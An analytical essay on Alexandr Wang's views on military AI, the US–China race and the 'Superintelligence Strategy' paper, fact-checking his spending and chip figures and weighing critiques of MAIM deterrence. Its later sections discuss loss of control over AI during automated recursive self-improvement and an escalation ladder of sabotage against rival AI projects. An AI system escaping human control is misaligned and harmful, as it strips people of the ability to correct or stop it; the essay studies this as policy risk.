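# Alexandr Wang's public views on AI risk, the US–China race and superintelligence

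## Who Wang is and what he told Congress about military AI in 2023

Alexandr Wang is an American technology executive who founded the data company Scale AI and has been Meta's chief AI officer since 2025. He grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where both his parents worked at the nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2016, aged 19, he dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to start Scale (The National, 2025). Contrary Research names Lucy Guo as his co-founder. Scale began by labelling data, which means tagging the contents of images or text so that AI models can learn from them. By 2023 it also sold testing, and its customers included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, General Motors and Toyota. From 2019 it also worked for the US military and intelligence agencies, though some investors had doubts and some employees resigned over it. Wang therefore had a commercial interest in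 much of what he urged Congress to do in 2023. The same applies to much of what he later urged in a newspaper advertisement addressed to President Trump, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes, and in testimony to Congress in April 2025.

His statements over those years use a few recurring terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Loss of control means humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Compute is the chips and computing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Wang said little about the first three in 2023, when he spoke about drones, budgets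 and hard drives.

### The case for speed

On 18 July 2023 Wang testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee chaired by Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, with Ro Khanna of California as its senior Democrat. The other witnesses were Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot. In *Man and Machine* (2024), the House Armed Services Committee's transcript of the hearing, Wang opens by arguing from history that the country that integrates new technology into warfighting fastest and best will win.

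Wang explained the reasoning behind the rule in *The AI War and How to Win It*, an essay he published in November 2022 and Gallagher entered in the record. His first example was Ukraine, where drones and AI-assisted targeting had helped a weaker army hold off a much richer one. He expected cheap autonomous swarms to turn aircraft carriers into large targets, and AI to out-plan human commanders within ten years. He thought the United States would react slowly because it had invested so much in older machines. Wang called this an innovator's dilemma, the business-school term for an established firm that keeps improving its old product while a newcomer builds the replacement. China had less to protect, and its 2017 national AI plan referred to "leapfrog development" in national security technology. Wang also feared that China would invade Taiwan within five years, perhaps as early as 2023, which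 would force America to fight with the weapons it already had.

The weakest step in Wang's argument is his claim about how long a lead lasts. He wrote that the winner of the decade would dominate economically and militarily for fifty years, and he used the atomic bomb as his precedent. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and the result was a long standoff between two nuclear powers rather than the lasting lead he had in mind.

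Wang told the subcommittee that "AI is China's Apollo Project", meaning a national effort with the state's full backing. He cited Chinese government spending, the drone swarms and radar-jamming systems of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the 79 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that China had launched since 2020. His best evidence was computer vision. He said Americans had invented the techniques, and China had then funded an industry to apply them, largely to watch its own population and suppress the Uyghurs, until Chinese teams topped the international leaderboards. He was much less alarmed about language models. He called the contest a "jump ball", but also said America had clearly raced ahead, since Beijing would distrust a technology it could not reliably censor.

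Wang also traced the argument to personal experience, telling the subcommittee that an investor trip to China four years earlier had been "both enlightening and unsettling". In a written statement to a Senate forum that December, Wang (2023) dated the trip to 2019 and said that when he returned, he made helping the United States and its allies adopt AI part of Scale's mission.

Wang told Congress that "data is actually the ammunition in an AI war." A model learns and reproduces patterns in its training data, so it does poorly on problems unlike anything in that data. Commercial models had been trained on essentially no military data. Wang therefore argued that China's vast surveillance of its citizens would be of "very limited help" on the battlefield, and that the advantage should go to whoever ran the most military hardware and kept what its sensors recorded. America had the largest fleet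 but wasted most of the recordings, because crews overwrote the hard drives or left them in closets.

Kitchen agreed with Wang on the value of military data. Wang repeatedly told the subcommittee that the Department of Defense generates 22 terabytes of data a day, orders of magnitude more than the PLA. In December he traced that figure to a single Air Force intelligence activity as of 2017, so the Pentagon's true total was presumably far higher. But he gave no figure for the PLA, so his comparison was a guess.

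Under the name "AI Overmatch", Wang made five recommendations:

1. Spend more on AI. The essay was bolder than the testimony here, with a plan to shift 25 per cent of the defence budget to "AI-enabled capabilities" by 2032.
2. Collect the military's data in one central repository, then label it so that models can learn from it.
3. Test and evaluate AI systems before deploying them.
4. Start new "pathfinder" programmes to build AI weapons and tools. Wang said there had been none since Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI programme, began in 2017.
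5. Train the defence workforce, from commanders down, to use AI.

Scale had something to sell under nearly every heading of Wang's advice. It labelled data for the Pentagon, was building a platform to evaluate language models, and had opened an AI centre in St Louis with more than 300 jobs. Two months before the hearing, it had launched Donovan, a decision-making tool for military planners that it marketed as "Ammunition in the AI War". By December Wang was asking for specific sums, including $500 million for AI-ready datasets across the government and $100 million for testing. Scale's commercial interest doesn't make his advice wrong, but it does mean that the figures he used to show urgency need checking.

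### Three times, ten times, or about the same

At the hearing, Wang said China was on track to spend roughly three times as much on AI as the US government that year, which TIME reported as three times more on developing AI tools. Before Wang spoke, Khanna had said that China was spending almost ten times as much as the US as a share of its military budget. Wang later gave matching percentages of 1 to 2 per cent for the PLA and 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for the Pentagon.

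The threefold figure was originally based on government-wide spending. In his December statement, Wang compared $14.75 billion in Chinese government spending in 2023 with a White House request of $5.5 billion for fiscal 2024, a ratio of 2.7. His footnote cites a law firm's note on the American budget, which is an unlikely source for a Chinese total. At the hearing, Representative Richard McCormick objected that private American investment should also count. Wang agreed that this investment was "an incredible sum" but said the gap was in military AI: "That is where China is investing 3X more."

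Wang did have a source for military spending, though it was less helpful than he suggested. The essay's figures come from *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study of Chinese military purchasing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The figures below are for 2020 and appear with the defence budgets Wang used. Each ratio compares either the two low estimates or the two high estimates.

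| 2020 | China | United States | China relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI spending | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | about 2 times |
| Defence budget | $178 billion | $693 billion | about a quarter |
| AI as share of defence budget | 0.9–1.5% | 0.12–0.19% | about 8 times |
| AI spending, adding US unmanned and autonomous systems | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | about 0.6 times |

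The American budget was 3.9 times the Chinese one, so if China spent twice as many dollars on AI, the share of its budget going to AI would be about eight times as large, which Wang rounded up to ten. A true tenfold gap in shares would mean China spent 2.6 times as many dollars. For the military, then, "ten times" and "three times" are roughly the same claim, the first measured in budget shares and the second in dollars. But Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, took both as multiples of the American amount, with China spending at least three times as much as the United States and sometimes ten times as much, and neither Wang nor Kitchen corrected her.

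Even the twofold gap is uncertain, because the two ends of the Chinese range measure different things. For the lower end, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 18,354 public equipment contracts for words such as "intelligent" and "unmanned" and judged that 343 of them, or 1.9 per cent, concerned AI or autonomy. That share of an equipment budget of about $86 billion is $1.6 billion. They called this a floor, because the most expensive projects are probably classified. The upper end comes from an earlier estimate of defence-related AI research in 2018, which gave the figure as a maximum and added that the true amount was "possibly much less". Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that Chinese military AI spending was "likely on par with that of the U.S. military".

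They also gave a second American figure, which Wang left out: $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. More than a third of the 343 Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so Wang's comparison included drones in the Chinese total but mostly excluded them from the American one. When they are included, as in the table's last row, America outspent China in dollars, and the gap in shares shrinks to a little over two to one. This may overstate American AI spending, since some of the money surely bought remotely piloted aircraft with little AI. Still, the evidence supports rough parity in 2020 and gives little support to a threefold Chinese lead. The American effort had also grown by the time Wang testified, when the Pentagon was requesting $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2024.

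Money is a poor guide to what an army can do with AI. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this point to a congressional commission in February 2024 in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes 2024). He accepted that Beijing's ambitions were large but found little public evidence of the PLA fielding particular AI systems. None of its lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy.

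Stokes expected China's military to face several obstacles in adopting AI. China had modernised by copying or stealing foreign designs, but there was less military AI to copy, and American export controls limited its access to chips. The service that then held most of the PLA's AI resources might not share them with rival services, skilled operators were scarce, and corruption had reportedly damaged parts of the missile forces. Ageing ships and aircraft would also take up part of the budget. The Communist Party's insistence on control could make commanders wary of systems whose decisions nobody can explain, though Stokes acknowledged that leaders might just as easily trust machines more than their officers.

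This conflicts with Wang's essay, which uses the innovator's dilemma to cast China as the nimble newcomer. Stokes described a PLA with rival bureaucracies and old equipment to maintain, much like the Pentagon. CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many Chinese specialists also worried that the PLA was behind the US military in AI. On policy, though, Stokes was close to Wang. He wanted the United States to build up its own military AI and constrain China's, and warned that Chinese secrecy could one day produce a nasty surprise. He also wanted talks with Beijing about AI risks, an idea Wang showed no enthusiasm for. More recent work, such as CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), describes a rapid Chinese push, so the obstacles of 2024 don't show that the PLA has stalled.

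### Testing, ethics and the question of control

Wang often talked about safety. When Slotkin asked what kept the witnesses up at night, he listed the PLA's investments and added that he worried about deploying AI "without proper guardrails". His remedy was always testing and evaluation. The Pentagon already had ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Wang thought them sound and wanted procurement officers to check every system against them before use. In December he described a version with stricter tests for riskier uses, and pointed out that the military tests nearly everything else it buys this way.

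That is a sensible rule for buying software. It deals with systems that are inaccurate, biased or unfit for their task, and it assumes that people can still switch them off. Members of the subcommittee raised the possibility of losing that control several times. In his opening remarks, Gallagher mentioned the idea that machines might "go beyond our ability to control them", and he later asked about public fear of "uncontrolled AI". Wang replied that America should lead in making sure AI follows American values, and returned to the subject of testing. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, relayed Elon Musk's argument that Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping AI from taking over their governments. Wang said it would be a stretch to call the two countries teammates, then talked about facial recognition.

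Musk had told Khanna that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, was five or six years away, and Khanna asked the witnesses for their own estimates. Wang gave no date. He called AGI "an ill-defined concept" that should not meaningfully affect planning, and said that predicting its arrival was often a way to distract from the current conversation. He did not himself name loss of control as a danger at any point in the hearing.

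The essay doesn't mention it either, even in a passage where a reader might expect it. Wang argued there for building a fully autonomous drone swarm because it would be "nearly impossible to subdue or disarm" and would "doggedly pursue any objective it is given".

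## The January 2025 letter to President Trump and the campaign that followed

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*. It read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" and pointed readers to a five-step plan. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Wang was a guest at the inauguration, along with Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg. Wang had spent the weekend talking to people joining the government, including some cabinet secretaries, and said of them, "They're listening."

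The plan was a letter to Trump, which Scale AI published in full. Wang described "a new kind of technological arms race" and listed five steps for the administration to begin in its first 100 days:

1. Spend AI money differently, then spend more. Wang wrote that China's government outspends America's about tenfold on "AI implementation and adoption". Leading technology companies, by his account, put roughly 60 per cent of their AI investment into compute, 30 per cent into data and 10 per cent into algorithms, while the federal government puts about 90 per cent into algorithms. He wanted Washington to move towards the companies' split and then exceed China's spending on putting AI to use.
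2. Build an AI workforce. An interagency task force would review every regulation that bears on AI jobs. Wang cited estimates that AI will create up to 50 million jobs and add up to $15.7 trillion to global output by 2030.
3. Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, by executive action, so that AI systems can use the data the government already holds.
4. Produce more energy. Trump's planned National Energy Council would launch a plan for the cheapest electricity in the world.
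5. "Ensure safety without stifling innovation", by checking existing rules for gaps and having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop tests.

Every step except the fourth would have helped Scale directly. Wang told Albergotti that compute and data together got only 10 per cent of federal AI money, so the first step, a 30 per cent share for data alone, would at least triple government spending on it. Applied to the $5.5 billion White House request that Wang had cited in 2023, that share would be about $1.65 billion a year for data, which Scale sells. The second step could have loosened rules covering the hundreds of thousands of contractors who labelled and wrote Scale's data. The third described work Scale already did for the Pentagon, and the fifth would have created demand for testing, which Scale also sold.

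Albergotti thought it a "huge mistake" to dismiss the ideas as self-interested hype. That may be right, but the numbers are poorly supported. The tenfold gap cited in 2023 was between shares of two military budgets, but in the letter Wang presented it as a gap in government spending, without a source. He also gave no source for the 90 per cent figure. Even if it is right, "algorithms" here includes academic and theoretical research, which governments fund partly because companies won't, so the way companies divide their spending is a poor guide to what a government should buy.

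### The regulatory proposal

Wang wanted to regulate AI by sector and by use. The White House would tell agency heads to work out where existing rules cover AI and where new ones are needed, and NIST would write standards and frameworks for testing AI systems. NIST is not a regulator, and Wang did not specify who would have to take its tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

He explained the thinking in April in written testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2025). He compared AI to a laptop, which people can use for research or for hacking, and said the government regulates the hacking rather than the laptop. The analogy works when a person misuses a tool, but it is much less useful when a system does harm nobody asked for, because there is no malicious user to punish.

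The main danger the letter describes is that America will fall behind China and stay behind. Wang's only comment on dangers from the technology itself was that testing frontier models would address "unforeseen risks". He did not mention loss of control, superintelligence or terrorist use of AI, though within two months he co-wrote a paper about all three. He also left out job losses, which he told Albergotti it was "within our control" to prevent. He said of his priorities, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

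### DeepSeek's chips

Two days after the ad appeared, Wang discussed DeepSeek, an AI company spun out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. DeepSeek had released one model on Christmas Day and then R1, which reasons through problems step by step. Newsio (2025), reposting a CNBC story, quotes Wang calling the Christmas model "earth-shattering" and placing DeepSeek "roughly on par with the best American models".

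He also told CNBC how he thought DeepSeek had done it. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said, according to Fortune (2025). The H100 was the flagship chip of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, until late 2024, and the United States had banned its export to China. Wang added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about the chips because of the ban, but he named no source. Elon Musk replied only "Obviously" to a clip of the interview and gave no evidence either.

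A week later, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a better-informed estimate. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) also put the total at about 50,000 chips, but counted Nvidia's whole Hopper family and warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100". It estimated that about 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 or so were H800s, a version Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. The rest were presumably H20s, the only Hopper chip Nvidia could still sell in China. DeepSeek shared all of them with High-Flyer. Wang may have heard a figure for Hoppers and repeated it as a figure for H100s.

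DeepSeek gave a much smaller number, but it counted only the chips used to train R1. CTV News reported that in September 2025 the company disclosed it had trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800s, and admitted for the first time that it also owned A100s, an older restricted chip. A House China Select Committee (2026) letter quotes Nvidia records that put the full training of V3, the model R1 was built on, at 2.788 million H800 hours, which 10,000 H800s could complete in under twelve days. These figures are consistent with the SemiAnalysis estimate, but they don't show how many chips DeepSeek owned, since a lab needs many more for experiments and for serving users.

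American officials have supported Wang's suspicion, but not his figure. In June 2025 a State Department official alleged that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the export ban. The official also alleged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies to get round the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports a later allegation about a newer model and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. DeepSeek probably had some restricted chips in January 2025, but Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s is about five times the best independent estimate.

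### How far behind is China?

Wang wrote to Trump that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were. At Davos he went further and claimed rough parity. Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, who was also there that week, disagreed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) quotes her saying the United States was "probably a year-plus ahead in models".

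Wang's letter and interview both look wrong about January 2025, though the letter holds up better. R1 matched o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had announced four months earlier, but OpenAI had already shown results from the much stronger o3. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

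The estimates for 2026 disagree partly because they measure different things. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI puts the gap since January at four months, but it measures the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the strongest are Chinese. CAISI (2026) judged that one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier.

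In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world for general ability, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the US–China gap "narrow and fragile". But British and American government testers found K3 well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

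Then the testing firm Artificial Analysis made its index harder, adding real software engineering, scientific work and more unpublished questions. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. The top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth, down from fourth on the old version. Qi, who runs an AI business, thinks the new test exposed a gap that easier benchmarks had hidden. That seems likely, because strong and weaker models get similar scores near the top of an easy test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Late in 2026, then, China is most plausibly seven to nine months behind, which is close to Epoch's average since 2023. Wang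 was right that the gap had shrunk to less than a year, but Chinese models never reached the parity he saw at Davos.

### Two hands in Doha

On 23 February 2025 Wang spoke about the "AI war" at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. His interviewer, Felix Salmon of the news site Axios, asked who in the audience agreed that America must win it. Two people raised their hands, and most of the room then raised theirs to disagree. TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025), the main account of the session, comes from Turkey's state broadcaster and is openly hostile to Wang.

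Salmon asked what America was fighting for. Wang replied that nearly every country and company would end up building its AI on either American or Chinese technology. Salmon brought up Edward Snowden, whose 2013 leaks exposed American mass surveillance, and asked whether a country in the Middle East or Africa had any good option if either government might read its data. Wang answered that American technology was better and closer to "free speech" values, but he did not address the surveillance. Qatar had already chosen American technology, signing a five-year agreement with Scale earlier that day for AI tools in its public services.

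TRT World objected that Washington was feeding the AI war it claimed to be defending against, and Wang's evidence partly supports this. He told Trump in the letter that China benchmarks its government spending against America's. In April he told Congress that the Bank of China had announced 1.4 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure in response to Stargate, an American data-centre project led by OpenAI. If China reacts this way, it will respond to an American attempt to outspend it by increasing its own spending again. Wang could fairly answer that China published its national AI plan in 2017, long before his ad, so he didn't start the race, though he may still have sped it up.

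### Congress and CSIS

On 9 April Wang appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee alongside Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In his written statement, Wang said that China led on data, America led on compute, and the two were tied on algorithms. He added that the country that won on data would "almost certainly" win overall. In January he had told Albergotti that the US government had far more data than the Chinese Communist Party in many areas, and that the link between computing power and AI capability was "undeniable". His two claims about data can be reconciled, since he thought nearly all the American data was unusable for AI. It is less clear which of the three factors he thought mattered most.

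Wang's remedy was a National AI Data Reserve, a central store of government data that every agency could use. Agencies would first prepare their data for AI, and Congress would consider tax credits to encourage companies to build up more data of their own. Within a year, each agency would also have to launch a major programme using AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Wang proposed no privacy safeguards for the reserve. In the U.S. House hearing record, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, asked another witness, former deputy energy secretary David Turk, whether Americans' personal information needed protection from AI. Turk said it did, and that this protection couldn't be left to companies with a profit motive.

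Wang told the committee that training large AI systems takes continuous power, so an enemy who could knock out the grid could also destroy America's ability to compete. He expected the first national security effects of AI to come in hacking, with AI agents and large data centres used to attack American systems. This danger is more concrete than any in the January letter. Turk agreed on the need for power but argued that Trump's tariffs, and plans to repeal clean-energy tax credits, would make building it slower and more expensive.

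Wang made most of his case against a patchwork of state rules in writing. States had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, with conflicting definitions, and he wanted one federal standard. In person, he had time to say only that he wanted to avoid a patchwork of state privacy laws.

He had more time to speak on 1 May at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), he described the stakes with China as economic and military strength. He argued that AI systems that are already improving quickly will improve even faster, so the race might have a "winner-take-all sort of dynamic".

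When asked about export controls, Wang called the subject complicated and never said whether to tighten or relax them. He said DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had matched American models with far less compute, so chips alone would not decide the race. He also said Huawei's new system offered about twice the computing power of Nvidia's leading one for five times the electricity, which he called "almost a perfect trade" for a country that builds power stations as fast as China does. In January he had attributed DeepSeek's success to a hidden stock of chips, but he now cited it as an example of what a lab could do without them. Later events suggest that chips still matter a great deal. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more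 if it loses all access to overseas computing.

Wang wanted international AI governance to follow American standards. He defended the national AI safety institutes, which test models in the United States and allied countries, against their reputation as "cells of doomers". He said their network could set global rules for how AI should behave, and so spread American technology and democratic values. In his April statement, he had asked Congress to keep China out of the network. Scale also had a stake in the institutes, because the American institute had picked it in February as its first outside evaluator.

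Wang told CSIS it was reasonable to fear putting "unfit or immature" AI in positions of great power, and again recommended testing. He also wanted many government processes to move to a "human on the loop" model, in which people supervise AI agents instead of doing the work themselves. Like his 2023 testing proposals, this depends on people still being able to stop a system that goes wrong.

### What became policy

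Wang's testing proposal is the one that most clearly became policy. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the part of NIST that replaced the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate Chinese frontier models and compare American systems with those of adversaries. CAISI also works with companies on testing and best practice. This is close to what Wang asked of NIST, but there is no evidence that his letter caused the change. The government was already testing models when he wrote, and Schmidt told the same House committee in April that the government needed a classified body to study China's AI.

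Trump set up the energy council, named the National Energy Dominance Council, in February 2025. He had announced it the previous November, so the idea did not come from Wang's letter. By May Trump had also signed an order on AI education, which served Wang's aim of preparing workers but was not the review of regulations Wang had requested.

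## "Superintelligence Strategy" and deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, six weeks after his "AI war" advertisement, Wang published a paper with Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would invite attack.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes three dangers. A state that alone had superintelligence could build weapons nobody else could counter. Terrorists and other rogue actors could use AI to design pathogens or hack critical infrastructure. Developers could also lose control of the AI, most plausibly during fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and humans would have little time to check what the systems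 were building.

The paper's answers are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nearly all the argument since has been about deterrence.

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities, chips and model weights away from rogue actors, much as governments restrict the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. States would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, while labs would guard their model weights and build models that refuse to help attackers. Rivals could cooperate on this, since neither the US nor China wants terrorists to have a bioweapon.

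Competitiveness means using AI to make a country stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to adopt AI-enabled weapons, including drones, and to manufacture advanced chips at home in case a crisis over Taiwan cuts off supply. They also want legal rules for AI agents and policies to soften the disruption from automation.

### How MAIM works

In "Superintelligence Strategy", deterrence takes the form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state watching a rival approach superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including the watching state. If the rival keeps control, it may soon be able to overwhelm other countries as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and perhaps to disarm their nuclear forces. The rival could promise to behave well, but nobody could hold it to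 the promise afterwards.

A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project probably also has the means. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most labs is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A lab could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would rather put into the race.

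The paper sets out a ladder of escalation. A state would begin by spying, then covertly interfere with a model's training. It could escalate to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on data centres and their power supply. It could also threaten things its rival values outside AI. The milder steps would slow the rival's project and let the state warn that harsher ones could follow. If everyone expects this response, no state should think a bid for monopoly worth starting, and nobody has to attack.

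Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already emerging, whether or not anyone plans it. They propose several measures to make it less dangerous:

- Rivals tell each other which projects they would treat as threats and how they would respond, and leave ordinary uses of AI alone.
- States develop cyber tools for disabling AI projects, so that leaders have an option short of bombing.
- Companies build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
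- Inspectors, helped by AI, eventually check what rival data centres are doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a drastic escalation. This is hard to combine with nonproliferation, because a lab would have to keep its model weights safe from terrorists while leaving its work open to a foreign intelligence service. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. A lab might manage to stop a criminal gang without stopping Chinese intelligence, but only if its security fell within a fairly narrow range.

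### The case against an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the monopoly strategy. They think its supporters assume that China would do nothing while America built a decisive weapon or lost control of one.

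China would have plenty of warning, because a programme on that scale would need enormous data centres and a large staff. It would be easy to find and hard to defend, and its public purpose would confirm the fears most likely to provoke an attack. Germany and Japan couldn't reach the original Manhattan Project's laboratories, but Soviet spies still got into Los Alamos.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose leaving everything to the companies, and they doubt that a moratorium triggered by dangerous AI abilities, such as hacking, would work. Armed forces want those abilities, and a treaty would have no force without a way to verify compliance. "Superintelligence Strategy" instead proposes what it calls the multipolar strategy, which relies on each power being able to stop the others.

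The argument against a Manhattan Project is stronger than the argument for MAIM because it assumes much less. Even a modest chance of Chinese sabotage is a good reason not to announce a race for global dominance, while the case for MAIM depends on deterrence working reliably for years.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

The name MAIM deliberately echoes nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD). Under MAD, neither superpower dared to attack because the other would still have enough weapons to destroy it in return.

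Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation with long experience of nuclear strategy, wrote one of the main critiques of MAIM. Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and added that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". MAIM requires each side to keep ready a first strike that would succeed, whereas peace between the superpowers depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail.

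Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid. MAD works by retaliation, whereas MAIM works by preemption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This distinction addresses some criticisms, including Wildeford and Delaney's doubt, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, that a victim could identify its attacker and retaliate reliably, as MAD requires. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible.

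But Iran is an awkward example because, unlike the United States and China, it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Preemption also did not resolve the dispute, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026.

MAD also depended on vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which left their populations exposed, but both kept protecting the weapons they would use to retaliate. Under MAIM, the exposed asset is the AI project. A state that sabotages its rival first might therefore gain an advantage, which a state that started a nuclear war could not expect. I think this is the most serious difference between the two, even if the comparison is treated as a teaching aid.

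### Seeing a project in time

A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations will find it harder to observe each other's progress than *Superintelligence Strategy* admits. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

Sabotage depends heavily on detecting a rival's project in time. To use invented numbers, suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, and sabotage then works 80 per cent of the time. The state would stop the project 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8). If the chance of detection fell to 30 per cent, the figure would drop to 24 per cent. Even perfect sabotage would raise it only to 30 per cent, so better cyberweapons can't make up for poor intelligence. This calculation leaves out false alarms, in which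 a state attacks a data centre that was no threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies need little excuse to watch foreign labs and that most labs are easy to penetrate. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection to MAIM, which needs good visibility to work. Their better answer is that fear of sabotage could push rivals to accept inspections.

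Delaney argues that China may see what American labs are doing and still misjudge what it will lead to, especially since influential people there are more skeptical than their American counterparts that large language models will scale up to superintelligence. But he expects the transition to take months or years, which would probably give China time to notice.

### Where the red line lies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also objected that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say the paper does give one, which is when a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation of AI without human help. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people.

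The line is clear in theory, but a lab could approach it gradually. Delaney describes "salami-slicing", in which a country adds computing capacity and enlarges its training runs in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. David Abecassis, another critic, worried that fully automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. They say that if those projections are wrong, states could agree on an earlier line with a wider margin.

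They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney similarly argues that the risk of a NATO country shooting down one of its aircraft restrains Russia, even though Russia doesn't know exactly when that would happen.

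Both examples involve events that everyone can see, since people notice a blackout and radar picks up a jet. But a company could go from automating most of its research to automating all of it without any visible change outside the building. States may be able to tolerate ambiguity about the response, but they would find it much harder to accept not knowing whether a rival has crossed the line.

### Whether sabotage would delay a project enough

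The RAND critics doubted that either country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop racing, because the state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged.

With the same invented numbers, a state that raced would have a 28 per cent chance of succeeding, even with excellent detection. If it would lose only the project by failing, it might well take those odds in the hope of dominating the world.

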